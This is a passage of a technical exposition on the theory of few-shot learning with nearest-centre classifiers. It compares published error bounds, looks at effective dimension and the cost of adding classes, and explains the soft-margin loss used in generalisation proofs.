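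$$\text{accuracy}\ge\frac{4\operatorname{tr}(B)^2}{8\left(1+\frac1n\right)^2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+16\left(1+\frac1n\right)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma B)+\mathbb E\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4}.$$

The published Theorem 3 has $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ in the middle of the denominator instead of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma B)$. This must be a misprint, since the theorem follows from Lemma 2, which has the product $\Sigma B$. Doubling every feature confirms this, because it multiplies $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ by 4 and all the other terms by 16, which changes the printed bound but none of the classifier's decisions.

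Cao and colleagues point out that $n$ appears only through $1+1/n$, so the bound levels off quickly. For two classes at the distance of the running example, the corresponding bound on the error is 90% at one shot, 78% at five, 73% at twenty and 71% in the limit. This limit is far above both the true error of 2.3% and the 20% that Cantelli's inequality gives with the exact variance.

The excess comes from one step in the proof. $G$ is a difference of two squared distances, and the proof bounds its variance by twice the sum of their variances. Both distances contain the same $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$, which cancels in $G$ but not in the bound, so the term $8\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ stays in the denominator however many shots there are. In the example, this term contributes 2 to a variance that should be 0.25.

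Measured accuracy shows the same diminishing returns. On mini-ImageNet tasks with five classes, a four-layer network trained on five-shot tasks reached 44.8% with one shot, 56.6% with two, 67.2% with five and 72.4% with ten, with the tenth shot adding half a point.

Two other results of Cao and colleagues fit the expansion of $G$ more specifically. The same architecture reached 48.9% accuracy at one shot and 68.9% at ten when trained on one-shot tasks, compared with 40.0% and 72.5% when trained on ten-shot tasks. With one shot, the product noise penalises variance in every direction, so reducing the total spread helps. With ten shots, this noise matters less and separating the centres helps more. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance also fell as the number of training shots rose on all three datasets they tried, which is consistent with this explanation.

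They also projected the features of the network trained on five-shot tasks onto 60 directions, chosen on the source classes to favour variance between classes over variance within them. One-shot accuracy rose by 5.5 points, to 50.2%, but ten-shot accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Directions that don't separate classes reduce accuracy mainly by making the estimated class centres less accurate, so removing them should help most when there are few shots.

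### Bounds without a Gaussian assumption

Luthra and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption of normality. They proved that a mistake can occur only if an estimated centre is more than some distance $\rho$ from the true one, the test point is more than some distance $\alpha$ from its own centre, or the test point's projection $X$ comes close to $d/2$. How close depends on $\alpha\rho$, because a centre error of length $\rho$ can shift the comparison for a point at distance $\alpha$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha\rho$.

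The shift stays small only if $\alpha\rho$ is at most $c\,d^2$ for some fixed fraction $c$. If both classes have variance $v$, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a long test deviation by $v/\alpha^2$ and that of a large error in either centre by $2v/(n\rho^2)$. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the first bound but requires a smaller $\rho$, which raises the second. Their sum is smallest when the two bounds are equal, and then equals $2\sqrt2\,V/(c\sqrt n)$. The correction for a finite number of shots therefore shrinks only as $n^{-1/2}$.

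The paper itself states a faster rate. For two classes its bound is $14\tilde V+28.5\,V/n$, but the proof divides the variance of an estimated centre by $n^2$ where it should divide by $n$. In March 2026, Luthra and colleagues restated the result with the slower rate. For two classes with equal variances, one version is

$$\text{error}\le 8\tilde V+\frac{8}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt V+V\right)+\frac{4V}{n},$$

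where $V$ now adds the two classes' variances and equals 8 in the example. A free parameter in the proof trades the first term against the others. Even with the best choice of it, the bound for the running example falls below 50% only at about 860,000 shots.

The March 2026 paper improves on this by bounding the variance of $G$ as a whole. The authors expand $G$ and note that the test point's variation along the joining line is uncorrelated with all the rest. They then bound the variance of the remaining terms and apply Chebyshev's inequality to $G$. For two classes with equal variances, their Theorem C.2 becomes

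$$\text{error}\le4\tilde V+\frac{12V^2+6V}{n}+\frac{3\left(\Theta+2(n-1)V^2\right)}{n^3},\qquad \Theta=\frac{\mathbb E\lVert z_i-\mu_i\rVert^4+\mathbb E\lVert z_j-\mu_j\rVert^4}{d^4}.$$

The correction now shrinks like $1/n$. $\Theta$ contains fourth moments because the squared length of a centre error is random, and it varies a lot in a class with a few extreme members. Averaging reduces this effect quickly, so $\Theta$ is multiplied by $1/n^3$.

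Theorem 4.1 in the same paper tightens the correction. The proof groups the terms that depend on the shots into three parts, which may be correlated. Theorem C.2 bounds the variance of their sum by three times the sum of their variances. Theorem 4.1, stated for $n\ge10$, uses the fact that the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations:

$$\text{error}\le4\tilde V+\left(\sqrt{\frac{4V^2+V}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac Vn}+\sqrt{\frac{\Theta+2(n-1)V^2}{n^3}}\right)^2 .$$

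The next table compares these bounds for the running example, where $\Theta=33$ if the classes are Gaussian.

| Shots $n$ | Cantelli, exact variance | Cao and colleagues | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem C.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 90% | not stated | 92,000% |
| 5 | 43% | 78% | not stated | 18,000% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% | 2,300% | 4,200% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 63% | 107% |
| unlimited | 20% | 71% | 25% | 25% |

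The error bound in Theorem C.2 falls below 50% at about 3,300 shots, and the one in Theorem 4.1 at about 1,500. Replacing Chebyshev's inequality with Cantelli's in the last step would lower these numbers to about 1,100 and 500 without further assumptions. These are still hundreds of times the number of shots used in few-shot learning, and the classifier's actual error is 12% at five shots.

### What the bounds lose: the effective dimension

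Almost all of the gap comes from replacing $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ with the larger $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2$. The product of test noise and centre noise has variance $4\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j))/n$, which is $2/n$ in the example. Luthra and colleagues derive this trace exactly, but then make the replacement to get a bound in terms of $V$, which increases $2/n$ to $128/n$. Simplifying $v_i^2+v_iv_j$ to $(v_i+v_j)^2$ doubles it to $256/n$, and the factor of three for possible correlation raises it to $768/n$. If the theorem kept the exact traces and were loosened only by the factor of three, its bound would fall below 50% at 28 shots.

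The ratio of the two quantities is the effective dimension of the class,

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

A class that spreads equally in $r$ directions and not at all in others has an effective dimension of $r$. In general, the effective dimension lies between 1 and $p$. The example has $D_{\mathrm{eff}}=64$, and the bound overestimates the variance of the product by this factor.

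High effective dimension helps because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A test point and an estimated centre may each be far from the true centre of its class, but if their deviations are spread over 64 directions, the products of the deviations in each direction have random signs and largely cancel when summed. With a single direction there is only one product, so no cancellation occurs.

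If $V$ and $\tilde V$ stay the same but all the variance perpendicular to the joining line is put into one direction, the effective dimension drops to about 1. The error with unlimited shots is still 2.3%, but for Gaussian classes the error with five shots rises from 12% to about 34%. A bound that depends only on $V$, $\tilde V$ and $n$ must also hold for this elongated class, so no better proof could bring it close to 12%. To get that close, the bound would also have to depend on the effective dimension.

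Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) keep it in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, which studies the nearest-centre rule in brains as well as artificial networks. They approximate the error on class $i$ by $Q(\mathrm{SNR})$, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. In the notation used here, with $V$ for class $i$ only, their main formula is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{1+\dfrac{v_j-v_i}{n\,d^2}}{2\sqrt{\tilde V_{ij}+\dfrac{\tilde V_{ji}}{n}+\dfrac{V_{ij}^2}{n\,D_{\mathrm{eff}}}}} .$$

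The numerator is the average margin with its bias, and the terms under the root correspond to the first three rows of the table of variances. Because $V^2$ is divided by $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$, a class with a large total variance can still be easy to learn from a few examples if that variance is spread over many directions.

The formula gives 20.7%, 7.9% and 3.7% for one, five and twenty shots in the running example. These figures are too low because the formula includes the product of the test noise and the error in the class's own centre, but omits the product of the test noise and the error in the rival centre. The omission is harmless if the two classes vary in different directions, but in the example they vary in the same directions. Adding the missing product, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i\Sigma_j)/(n\,d^4)$, under the root raises the one-shot figure to 26.4%, and the variance of the last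 part of $G$ accounts for the remaining increase to 29.6%. The formula is also an approximation rather than a guarantee, because it assumes that $G$ is close to normal, which is false for the elongated class.

### Tests on trained networks

Real features can be more favourable than the running example. The correction in Theorem 4.1 grows roughly with $V^2$. With the same $\tilde V$ but $V=1$ instead of 8 (again adding both classes), the correction would fall below 50% at about 50 shots instead of 1,500, provided the tails are not heavy.

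In 2025, Luthra and colleagues evaluated an optimised form of their first bound on ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, averaging over ten two-class tasks. The bound was below 45% at 500 shots and at most 25% at a million. The 25% figure comes from their project page and is for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The value at 500 shots depends on the mistaken division by $n^2$. In the restated bound, the term $8(\sqrt V+V)/\sqrt n$ alone exceeds 50% at 500 shots once $V$ is above about 0.6. The value at a million shots is more reliable because the centres are then almost exact and the correction is small unless $V$ is large.

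The 2026 test used frozen, pretrained encoders. Most were trained on unlabelled ImageNet-1K images, and two, CLIP and SigLIP, on images with captions. Luthra and colleagues drew two mini-ImageNet classes at random, estimated each class's centre from $n$ of its training images, and measured the error on test images. They repeated this five times with new classes and shots. The bound from Theorem 4.1 fell below 50% at moderate numbers of shots and followed the measured error, while the restated 2025 bound stayed above 50%.

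This supports the theorem's usefulness for real features, but the test was small, since five draws can cover only a few of mini-ImageNet's 4,950 pairs of classes. Mini-ImageNet is also part of ImageNet-1K, so the vision-only encoders had trained on the test classes, though without their labels. The theorem still applies, because it takes the features and the two classes as given, but the result is not evidence about unseen classes. Computing the bound also requires the variances and fourth moments of both classes, and estimating these takes far more labelled images than a few-shot learner has.

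Luthra and colleagues also trained four kinds of self-supervised network from scratch on mini-ImageNet. During training, the directional CDNV fell from about 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while the total CDNV fell only modestly. The limiting bound $4\tilde V$ was therefore between about 12% and 50% at the end of training.

### Does the guarantee extend to linear probes?

Both papers by Luthra and colleagues extend their bounds to linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the frozen features. They do this by noting that the nearest-centre rule is itself linear, so the best linear classifier can do no worse.

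That is true of the linear rule with the lowest error on the whole population, but nobody can find this rule from $n$ examples. The 2025 paper defines its probe as a linear classifier that minimises the error on the shots, which doesn't guarantee a low error on test points. In the running example, the two classes have identical distributions in the 63 coordinates other than the one along the joining line, so no rule based on those 63 can beat guessing. Yet with up to 32 shots per class, or 64 points in all, some hyperplane in these 63 dimensions separates the shots perfectly and is still wrong on half of all test points. The nearest-centre rule is wrong on only 12% at five shots.

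Actual training procedures do not pick such a hyperplane, and fitted probes usually do better than nearest centres. With 100 shots per class and all of the dataset's classes to distinguish, the self-supervised networks of Luthra and colleagues reached 72.9% accuracy on mini-ImageNet with a probe and 69.0% with nearest centres. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 86.3% and 85.3%. A network trained with labels was an exception on CIFAR-10, where the probe reached 95.6% and nearest centres 95.7%. The difference is tiny, but it could not occur if every fitted probe did at least as well as nearest centres.

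## How the error depends on the number of classes

A mini-ImageNet task has five new classes, but a face recognition system may have to tell thousands of people apart. Each added class brings another centre that might lie closer to a test point than the centre of its own class. To account for this, the theory multiplies the two-class error by $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of classes. The result is close to the true error for some feature maps and far too high for others.

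### From two classes to many

Take a test point $z$ from class $i$. The nearest-centre classifier gets it wrong only if at least one of the $k-1$ rival centres is as close to $z$ as the centre of class $i$. The union bound says that the probability of at least one such event is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{mistake})\le\sum_{j\ne i}\Pr\big(\lVert z-\hat\mu_j\rVert\le\lVert z-\hat\mu_i\rVert\big).$$

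Each term on the right is the error on class $i$ in a task that contains only classes $i$ and $j$. Since all the classes come independently from the same population, every term has the same average over random tasks. Call this average $e_2$, the transfer error with two classes. Then

$$\mathcal L(f)\le(k-1)\,e_2 .$$

Any bound for two classes now gives one for $k$ classes. Galanti and colleagues obtained the first bound of this kind in 2021. They showed that a mistake against rival $j$ requires either that the test point lies at least a quarter of the way to the rival's centre, or that the errors of the two estimated centres add up to at least half that distance. Chebyshev's inequality limits both probabilities, and summing over the rivals gives

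$$\mathcal L(f)\le16\,(k-1)\left(1+\frac1n\right)\bar V,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average CDNV over pairs of new classes. In their 2022 paper, Galanti and colleagues summarise this as a bound of order $k+k/n$ times the average CDNV.

The factor $k-1$ quickly makes a two-class guarantee useless as the number of classes grows. Random guessing among $k$ classes has an error of $1-1/k$, so a bound of $(k-1)e_2$ beats guessing only if $e_2<1/k$. This requires a two-class error below 20% for five classes and below 0.1% for 1,000. The 2026 theorem of Luthra and colleagues contains the same sum over rival classes. With unlimited shots and classes of similar spread, its error bound is $4(k-1)\tilde V$, where $\tilde V$ is the average directional CDNV. For their self-supervised networks, this limiting bound rises from about 12% to 50% for two classes to about 50% to 200% for five. They tested the theorem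 only on two classes, where $k-1$ equals 1.

### What the sum counts twice

If a photograph is so dark that its feature vector lies in the middle of all the classes, the vector may be closer to the centres of 50 other classes than to the centre of its own. The union bound counts this as 50 errors, although the classifier makes only one.

An exact formula shows how much this matters. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, studied classifiers that compute each class's score from that class's examples alone. The nearest-centre rule is one of these, because adding a vase class does not move the lion centre. Fix a test point and the estimated centre of its own class, and let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn rival class has an estimated centre closer to the point. Once the point and its own centre are fixed, the rivals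 are independent, so the classifier gets past all of them with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}$. Averaging over test points and their centres gives

$$\mathcal L(f)=1-\mathbb E\big[(1-q)^{k-1}\big].$$

With $k=2$ this is $\mathbb E[q]=e_2$. The union bound replaces $1-(1-q)^{k-1}$ with the larger $(k-1)q$. This changes the result little if $q$ is far below $1/k$ for every point, but a lot if a few difficult points have a large $q$.

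For example, suppose the two-class error is 1% and a task has 100 classes, so the union bound is 99%. If every point has $q=1\%$, the error is $1-0.99^{99}\approx63\%$. If instead 2% of the points have $q=50\%$ and the rest have $q=0$, the two-class error is still 1%, but the 100-class error is only about 2%, and adding more classes never raises it above 2%.

The formula also gives a slightly better bound at no cost. The function $(1-q)^{k-1}$ is convex in $q$, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average $q$. Hence

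$$\mathcal L(f)\le1-(1-e_2)^{k-1}.$$

This never exceeds 100%. For five classes and a two-class error of 10%, it gives 34% where the union bound gives 40%.

The double counting is worse when there are few shots. The table extends the running example to five Gaussian classes whose centres all lie 1 apart. In the last column, the four margins against the rival classes are treated as jointly normal.

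| Shots $n$ | Two-class error | Union bound, five classes | Five-class error, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | over 118% | 60% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 49% | 31% |
| unlimited | 2.3% | 9% | 7% |

The union bound is about a quarter too high with exact centres and about twice the error with one shot. If that shot is unrepresentative, the estimated centre of the test point's own class is in the wrong place. This makes a mistake more likely in all four comparisons at once, so the mistakes tend to coincide.

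### Classes for which the factor is real

Whether a better proof could remove the factor $k-1$ depends on which variances we know. The next two calculations are short and do not come from the published papers.

Suppose first that only the directional variances are known, and that the classifier uses exact centres. Put the centre of class $c$ at $r\,e_c$, where the $e_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so that any two centres are $d=r\sqrt2$ apart. Most points of class $i$ lie close to their centre, but for each rival class $j$, a point is shifted by slightly more than $r\,e_j$ with probability $q$. This takes it just over halfway to the rival centre, so the classifier assigns it to class $j$. Each point is shifted towards at most one rival, so the probabilities add and the error is exactly $(k-1)q$.

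The jump has length $d/2$ along the line joining the two centres and contributes $q\,d^2/4$ to the variance along that line, so $q$ is close to $4\tilde V$ and the error is close to $4(k-1)\tilde V$. Both are slightly below these values because the points that do not jump must lie a little to the other side of the centre to keep the mean in place, which adds some variance. With five classes and $\tilde V=0.01$, the exact value of $q$ is 3.83% and the error is 15.3%, compared with 15.4% for the sum of the four Cantelli bounds.

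A proof that uses only the directional variances therefore cannot do much better than the factor $k-1$. The construction is extreme but not absurd, since it resembles a set of lion photographs in which a few also show a bus, a vase or a guitar, but none shows more than one of these.

### Avoiding the factor with the total variance

In this construction, each additional class adds another kind of jump, which increases the total variance of class $i$. The CDNV is about $V=(k-1)q/2$, so the error is about $2V$ for any number of classes. A bound based on the total variance might therefore not need the factor $k-1$.

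If the classes are fixed, the error can be bounded without a factor of $k$, the number of classes. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between any two class centres, $v_{\max}$ the largest class variance, and $V=v_{\max}/d_{\min}^2$. With exact centres, a test point can be mistaken for a rival class only if it lies at least $d_{\min}/2$ from its own centre. This condition is the same for every rival, and by Chebyshev's inequality it holds with probability at most $4V$.

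With estimated centres, suppose that the test point and all $k$ estimated centres lie less than $d_{\min}/4$ from their true centres. By the triangle inequality, the point is then less than $d_{\min}/2$ from its own estimated centre and more than $d_{\min}/2$ from every other, so the classifier gets it right. The test point violates the condition with probability at most $16V$, and each estimated centre with probability at most $16V/n$. The error is therefore at most

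$$16V\left(1+\frac kn\right).$$

Only the part of the bound from estimating the centres still grows with $k$, because each additional estimated centre might be far from its true position. For 1,000 classes and five shots, this bound is $3{,}216\,V$, while summing over rivals gives about $19{,}200\,V$ if all pairs have the same CDNV. With unlimited shots, the two bounds are $16V$ and about $16{,}000\,V$.

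The bound is useful only for tightly collapsed classes. In the running example even $4V$ is 1,600%, and the sum of directional bounds is much better for five classes. The two bounds can be compared directly when a class has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. Its total variance is then at most $p\,\sigma^2$, so the error with exact centres is at most $4p\,\sigma^2/d_{\min}^2$. This has the number of dimensions $p$ where the sum of directional bounds has $k-1$, so it is smaller when there are more rival classes than dimensions.

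### Why random classes bring the factor back

The transfer error is an average over random tasks, so $d_{\min}$ is random too. The more classes a task has, the more likely two of them are to lie close together.

Suppose that for any given class, one random rival in 1,000 is so similar that the features cannot separate the two. The probability that a given class has such a rival is about 0.4% in a five-class task and 63% in a 1,000-class task. As long as this probability is small, it is approximately $(k-1)/1{,}000$, so it grows by the same factor of $k-1$. The factor also follows from the algebra. For a given test class, the inverse squared distance to the nearest rival is at most the sum of the inverse squared distances to all rivals. If one rival is very close, its term dominates the sum, so the sum is only slightly larger than that term. Averaging the sum over random classes then gives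 $k-1$ equal terms.

How fast close pairs appear as classes are added depends on the population of classes. Galanti and colleagues proved that if $N$ centres are spread uniformly over a unit cube in $p$ dimensions, their expected smallest distance is at least a constant times $N^{-2/p}\sqrt p$. Going from 5 to 1,000 centres lowers this bound by a factor of 200 in two dimensions but by only 4% in 256. Adding classes would therefore matter little if their centres were spread uniformly in many dimensions. But real classes come in families, such as breeds of dog, and a feature map may place a whole family in a small region.

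### The effect of the tails

A union bound adds up the probabilities of the individual misclassifications, so how much it grows with the number of classes depends on how quickly those probabilities fall as the centres move apart. Suppose the classifier uses exact centres, all a distance $d$ apart, and each class has standard deviation $\sigma$ along every line joining two centres. How large must $d/\sigma$ be to guarantee an error of at most 5%?

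If only the variance is known, the condition is $4(k-1)\sigma^2/d^2\le0.05$. For Gaussian classes, it is $(k-1)\,Q(d/2\sigma)\le0.05$, where $Q$ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

| Classes $k$ | $d/\sigma$ needed, variance only | $d/\sigma$ needed, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 89 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 283 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,944 | 10.7 |

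The required distance grows like $\sqrt k$ in the first case and like $\sqrt{\log k}$ in the second. The factor $k-1$ therefore matters little under the Gaussian assumption, where going from 1,000 to a million classes increases the required distance by less than three standard deviations.

Abramovich and Pensky (2015), in *Classification with many classes*, worked out the Gaussian case with estimated centres. They assume that all classes have the same known covariance matrix, and measure distance in each direction in units of the standard deviation there (the Mahalanobis distance). For spherical classes their rule is the ordinary nearest-centre classifier. If every class has $n$ shots, its error is at most $\alpha$ whenever each pair of centres satisfies

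$$\text{distance}^2\ge8\left(1+\frac1n\right)\Lambda_k\left[1+\frac1{\sqrt{2n}}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2p}{\Lambda_k}}\right)\right],\qquad \Lambda_k=\ln\frac{k-1}\alpha .$$

With unlimited shots and 1,000 classes, an error of 5% requires a distance of 8.9 standard deviations, not much more than the 7.8 in the table. With five shots and 256 features, it requires 18.5, because errors in the centres add up across the dimensions. Two classes already require 12.5 under the same conditions, so having 500 times as many classes increases the required distance by less than half.

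Abramovich and Pensky also give a lower limit on the error that applies to every classifier, even one that knows the exact centres. They derive it from Fano's inequality, an information theory result that limits how reliably one can identify one of many messages from a noisy signal. If the squared distances are at most $2a\ln(k-1)$, the error on at least one class is at least $1-a-\ln2/\ln(k-1)$. For example, with 1,000 classes and $a=0.5$, if all centres are within 2.6 standard deviations of each other, the error on some class is at least 40%. The published theorem states the condition only for the smallest distance, but the argument works only if all pairs satisfy it. If just two classes were close together and all the others were far away, guessing between those two would limit the error to 50%, but the stated formula can give a lower limit above that. With the condition corrected, the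 squared distance has to grow like $\log k$ to keep the error small when all classes are equally far apart.

More classes can even help a classifier that first chooses which features to use. Abramovich and Pensky test each feature for differences among all the class means, and a weak difference is easier to detect when it recurs across many classes. Their condition sets a minimum for the average squared deviation of a class mean from the overall mean, in units of the noise variance of an estimated class mean. For 256 features and a 5% risk of a wrong selection, this minimum is 64 with two classes but only about 2.3 with 100. The plain nearest-centre classifier doesn't get this benefit because it uses every feature.

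### A second union bound that costs only a logarithm

The 2022 proof by Galanti and colleagues contains another union bound, over pairs of source classes. The proof requires the clustering of the training images to be representative of the two underlying classes for all $\ell(\ell-1)$ ordered pairs at once. Mini-ImageNet, with 64 source classes, has 4,032 such pairs, but $\ell^2$ appears in the final bound only inside a logarithm.

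The allowance for sampling error grows slowly with the number of classes $\ell$. The proof sets the failure probability of each pair to $\delta/(2\ell(\ell-1))$, so the probability that any pair fails is at most $\delta/2$. Lowering the failure probability widens the allowance, but only like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\text{failure probability})}$, because the sampling error is an average of a bounded quantity over $m$ examples and its tails fall off exponentially. At $\delta=0.05$, covering all 4,032 pairs instead of one multiplies this square root by 1.8. With Chebyshev's inequality, the factor would have been about 63.

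No such choice exists in the sum over rival classes. The probability that an image of a lion lies closer to the bus centre than to the lion centre is a property of the feature map, and a test point is a single draw rather than an average over 600 images. Without an assumption about the tails of the class distributions, the proof can use only their variance, so the number of rivals multiplies the error.

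### Accuracy as classes are added

The exact formula helps interpret accuracy curves because $(1-q)^{k-1}$ is close to 1 when $q$ is far below $1/k$ and close to 0 when $q$ is far above it. The accuracy with $k$ classes is therefore roughly the share of test points for which a random rival class scores higher than the correct one with probability $q$ below $1/k$. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes mainly adds errors on points with $q$ between 0.1% and 1%.

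Accuracy on tasks with fewer classes than the dataset contains can be calculated without extrapolation. For each test point, Zheng and colleagues count how many rival centres are farther away than its own, and use this count to calculate the share of smaller tasks in which the classifier is right. If a mini-ImageNet image lies closer to exactly one of the 19 rival centres than to its own, the classifier gets it wrong in the full 20-class task but right in 15/19, or 79%, of the five-class tasks that include its class. Five-class accuracy can therefore be high even when the classifier does poorly on all 20 classes together.

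Zheng and colleagues also trained three classifiers on images of characters from the Telugu script, with 50 training images per character. Accuracy was lower with all 400 characters than with 100. The table compares the errors with those the formula would predict from the 100-character error if every test image were equally difficult.

| Classifier | Error, 100 characters | Error, 400 characters | Prediction for 400 if all images were equally difficult |
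|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Logistic regression | 15.1% | 28.9% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 24.2% | 45.5% | 67% |

The number of competing classes quadrupled, but each error less than doubled, as one would expect if a minority of difficult images caused most mistakes. This evidence for the nearest-centre rule is indirect because all three classifiers learned from every class jointly, and it is limited to a single random selection of 100 characters.

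Predicting accuracy for more classes than are available is harder, because it depends on rival classes that rarely appear in a small sample. In a ten-class task, the classifier labels an image with $q=5\%$ correctly with probability 63%, and the result is then the same as for an image with $q=0$. In a 100-class task, it would almost certainly mislabel the image with $q=5\%$.

Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, trained a small neural network to estimate $1-q$ for each test point from its distances to the available classes. They adjusted these estimates to match the accuracy measured on smaller sets of classes. In one test, they used 10 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection to predict the accuracy of the nearest-centre rule on all 100, with frozen features from a network trained on ImageNet. Their prediction error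 was 18% lower than with the regression method by Zheng and colleagues, and 7% lower than with an older method that smooths the distribution of distances to rivals.

Both groups also tried one-shot face recognition, with 1,672 people and one labelled photograph of each, and the smoothing method did best. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, its predictions for all 1,672 people were typically off by 5.3 percentage points when it started from 100 people and by 2.4 when it started from 400. Slavutsky and Benjamini found that its prediction error was 38% lower than their own method's on the same faces. They say that the choice of initial classes adds considerable error, which no method can remove once the classes have been chosen.

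Privacy research has measured accuracy on much larger populations, where each person is a class to be identified from their data. Not all of these systems are nearest-centre classifiers, but their results show how much the decline in accuracy can vary. In *Expanding the attack surface*, the accuracy of identifying people from location or grocery shopping records fell slowly, as a third-degree polynomial in the logarithm of the population size. A logarithmic decline like this arises when the values of $q$ are spread over many orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase in the number of classes causes a similar further share of points to be misclassified.

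*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025) reports a much steeper decline for two other tasks, recognising the author of a text and recognising phone users by whom they contact. Both methods were very accurate in small groups but deteriorated quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Most of their test points must have had a $q$ of around 0.1% to 1%, which is too small to matter in a group of ten but large enough to cause a mistake in a group of several thousand.

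## The margin parameter and what it costs

The bounds so far take the feature map as given, but it depends on the network's training images. A guarantee based on those images must therefore hold for every feature map that training could have produced. Counting mistakes works badly here because a tiny change in the features can change the count completely. Galanti and colleagues replace the count with a loss that changes gradually, at a rate set by the margin $\Delta$.

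### Why a count of mistakes is too abrupt

Suppose one feature map places every lion a millionth of a unit closer to the lion centre than to the school-bus centre, and a second map places every lion closer to the bus centre by the same amount. The two maps are practically identical, but the nearest-centre classifier labels all the lions correctly with the first map and none with the second.

A proof about infinitely many feature maps has to group similar maps. If similar maps had similar losses, the proof could check one map from each group, and the number of groups would measure how much freedom the training had. But the 0–1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so a small change in the map can flip a prediction and change the loss from 0 to 1. Checking one map therefore doesn't bound the losses of similar maps. VC theory counts labellings instead, but this again gives bounds that need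 far too many examples.

The CDNV changes smoothly as long as the class centres stay apart, but it has no upper limit. A single pair of classes whose centres nearly coincide can make its average very large, even though that pair can add at most 100% to the error. A more suitable loss would change gradually and never exceed 1.

### The soft-margin loss

For a test point $z$ of class $i$ and a rival class $j$, let

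$$r=\lVert z-\hat\mu_i\rVert-\lVert z-\hat\mu_j\rVert$$

be the distance to its own estimated centre minus the distance to the rival's. The classifier is right when $r$ is negative. The soft-margin loss is

$$\ell_\Delta(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r<-\Delta,\\ 1+r/\Delta & \text{if } -\Delta\le r\le 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } r>0.\end{cases}$$

The loss is 0 for a point that is closer to its own centre by more than $\Delta$. It rises linearly to 1 as the difference between the two distances shrinks from $\Delta$ to 0, and stays at 1 for misclassified points. With $\Delta=0.1$, a point that is closer to its own centre by 0.2 has loss 0, and one that is closer by 0.03 has loss 0.7.

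The loss lies between two counts:

$$\mathbb 1[r>0]\;\le\;\ell_\Delta(r)\;\le\;\mathbb 1[r>-\Delta].$$

The left side counts ordinary mistakes, so an upper bound on the average loss also bounds the error. The right side is a stricter count that includes every point without a margin of $\Delta$. The average loss is the mean of these stricter counts as the required margin ranges from 0 to $\Delta$, so it grows with $\Delta$.

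The slope of the loss is at most $1/\Delta$. If a new feature map moves every feature vector by at most $\epsilon$, the test point and both estimated centres each move by at most $\epsilon$. This changes $r$ by at most $4\epsilon$ and the loss by at most $4\epsilon/\Delta$. For the two nearly identical maps above and $\Delta=0.1$, the losses differ by less than a ten-thousandth. Galanti describes this loss as central to the proof because the limit on its slope allows statistical tools to compare the source images with the classes they were drawn from. The drawback is a factor of $1/\Delta$ in the terms of the final bound that account for the network's complexity.

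### Bounding the loss by the CDNV

Lemma 6 of Galanti and colleagues connects the new loss to class separation. If $\Delta$ is at most a tenth of the distance $d$ between the true centres, the average loss over shots and test points satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\ell_\Delta\;\le\;12\left(1+\frac1n\right)V_{ij}+\frac{100}{n}\left(V_{ij}+V_{ji}\right).$$

A short argument proves this with room to spare. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the test point's deviation from its true centre, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the errors of the estimated centres. The point is at most $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert+\lVert e_i\rVert$ from its own estimated centre and at least $d-\lVert\varepsilon\rVert-\lVert e_j\rVert$ from the rival's. It can therefore fail to have a margin of $\Delta$ only if

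$$2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert+\lVert e_i\rVert+\lVert e_j\rVert\;\ge\;d-\Delta\;\ge\;0.9\,d .$$

This requires $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\ge0.3\,d$ or an error of at least $0.15\,d$ in at least one of the two centres. By Chebyshev's inequality, the first has probability at most $11.1\,V_{ij}$ and the second at most $\frac{44.4}{n}(V_{ij}+V_{ji})$. Both bounds are smaller than the corresponding terms in the lemma.

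The proof in the appendix is longer because it also covers classes that spread equally in all directions. For general classes, its last line has 128 where the lemma has 12, but the short argument shows that 12 is correct.

Averaged over all ordered pairs of classes, the lemma's bound is $12+212/n$ times the average CDNV. With five shots the factor is 54.4, so for two classes the bound is below 50% only if the average CDNV is below about 0.009.

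### How the margin doubles twice

The proof begins with mistakes on new classes and ends with the training images of the source classes. The margin grows on the way.

| Step | Loss after the step | Where the loss applies |
|---|---|---|
| Replace mistakes with the soft-margin loss | $\ell_\Delta$ | pairs of new classes |
| Pass to the source classes (Lemma 4) | $\ell_{2\Delta}$ | distributions of the source classes |
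| Pass to the training images (Lemma 5) | $\ell_{4\Delta}$ | the $m$ images of each source class |
| Apply Lemma 6 with margin $4\Delta$ | CDNV | the $m$ images of each source class |

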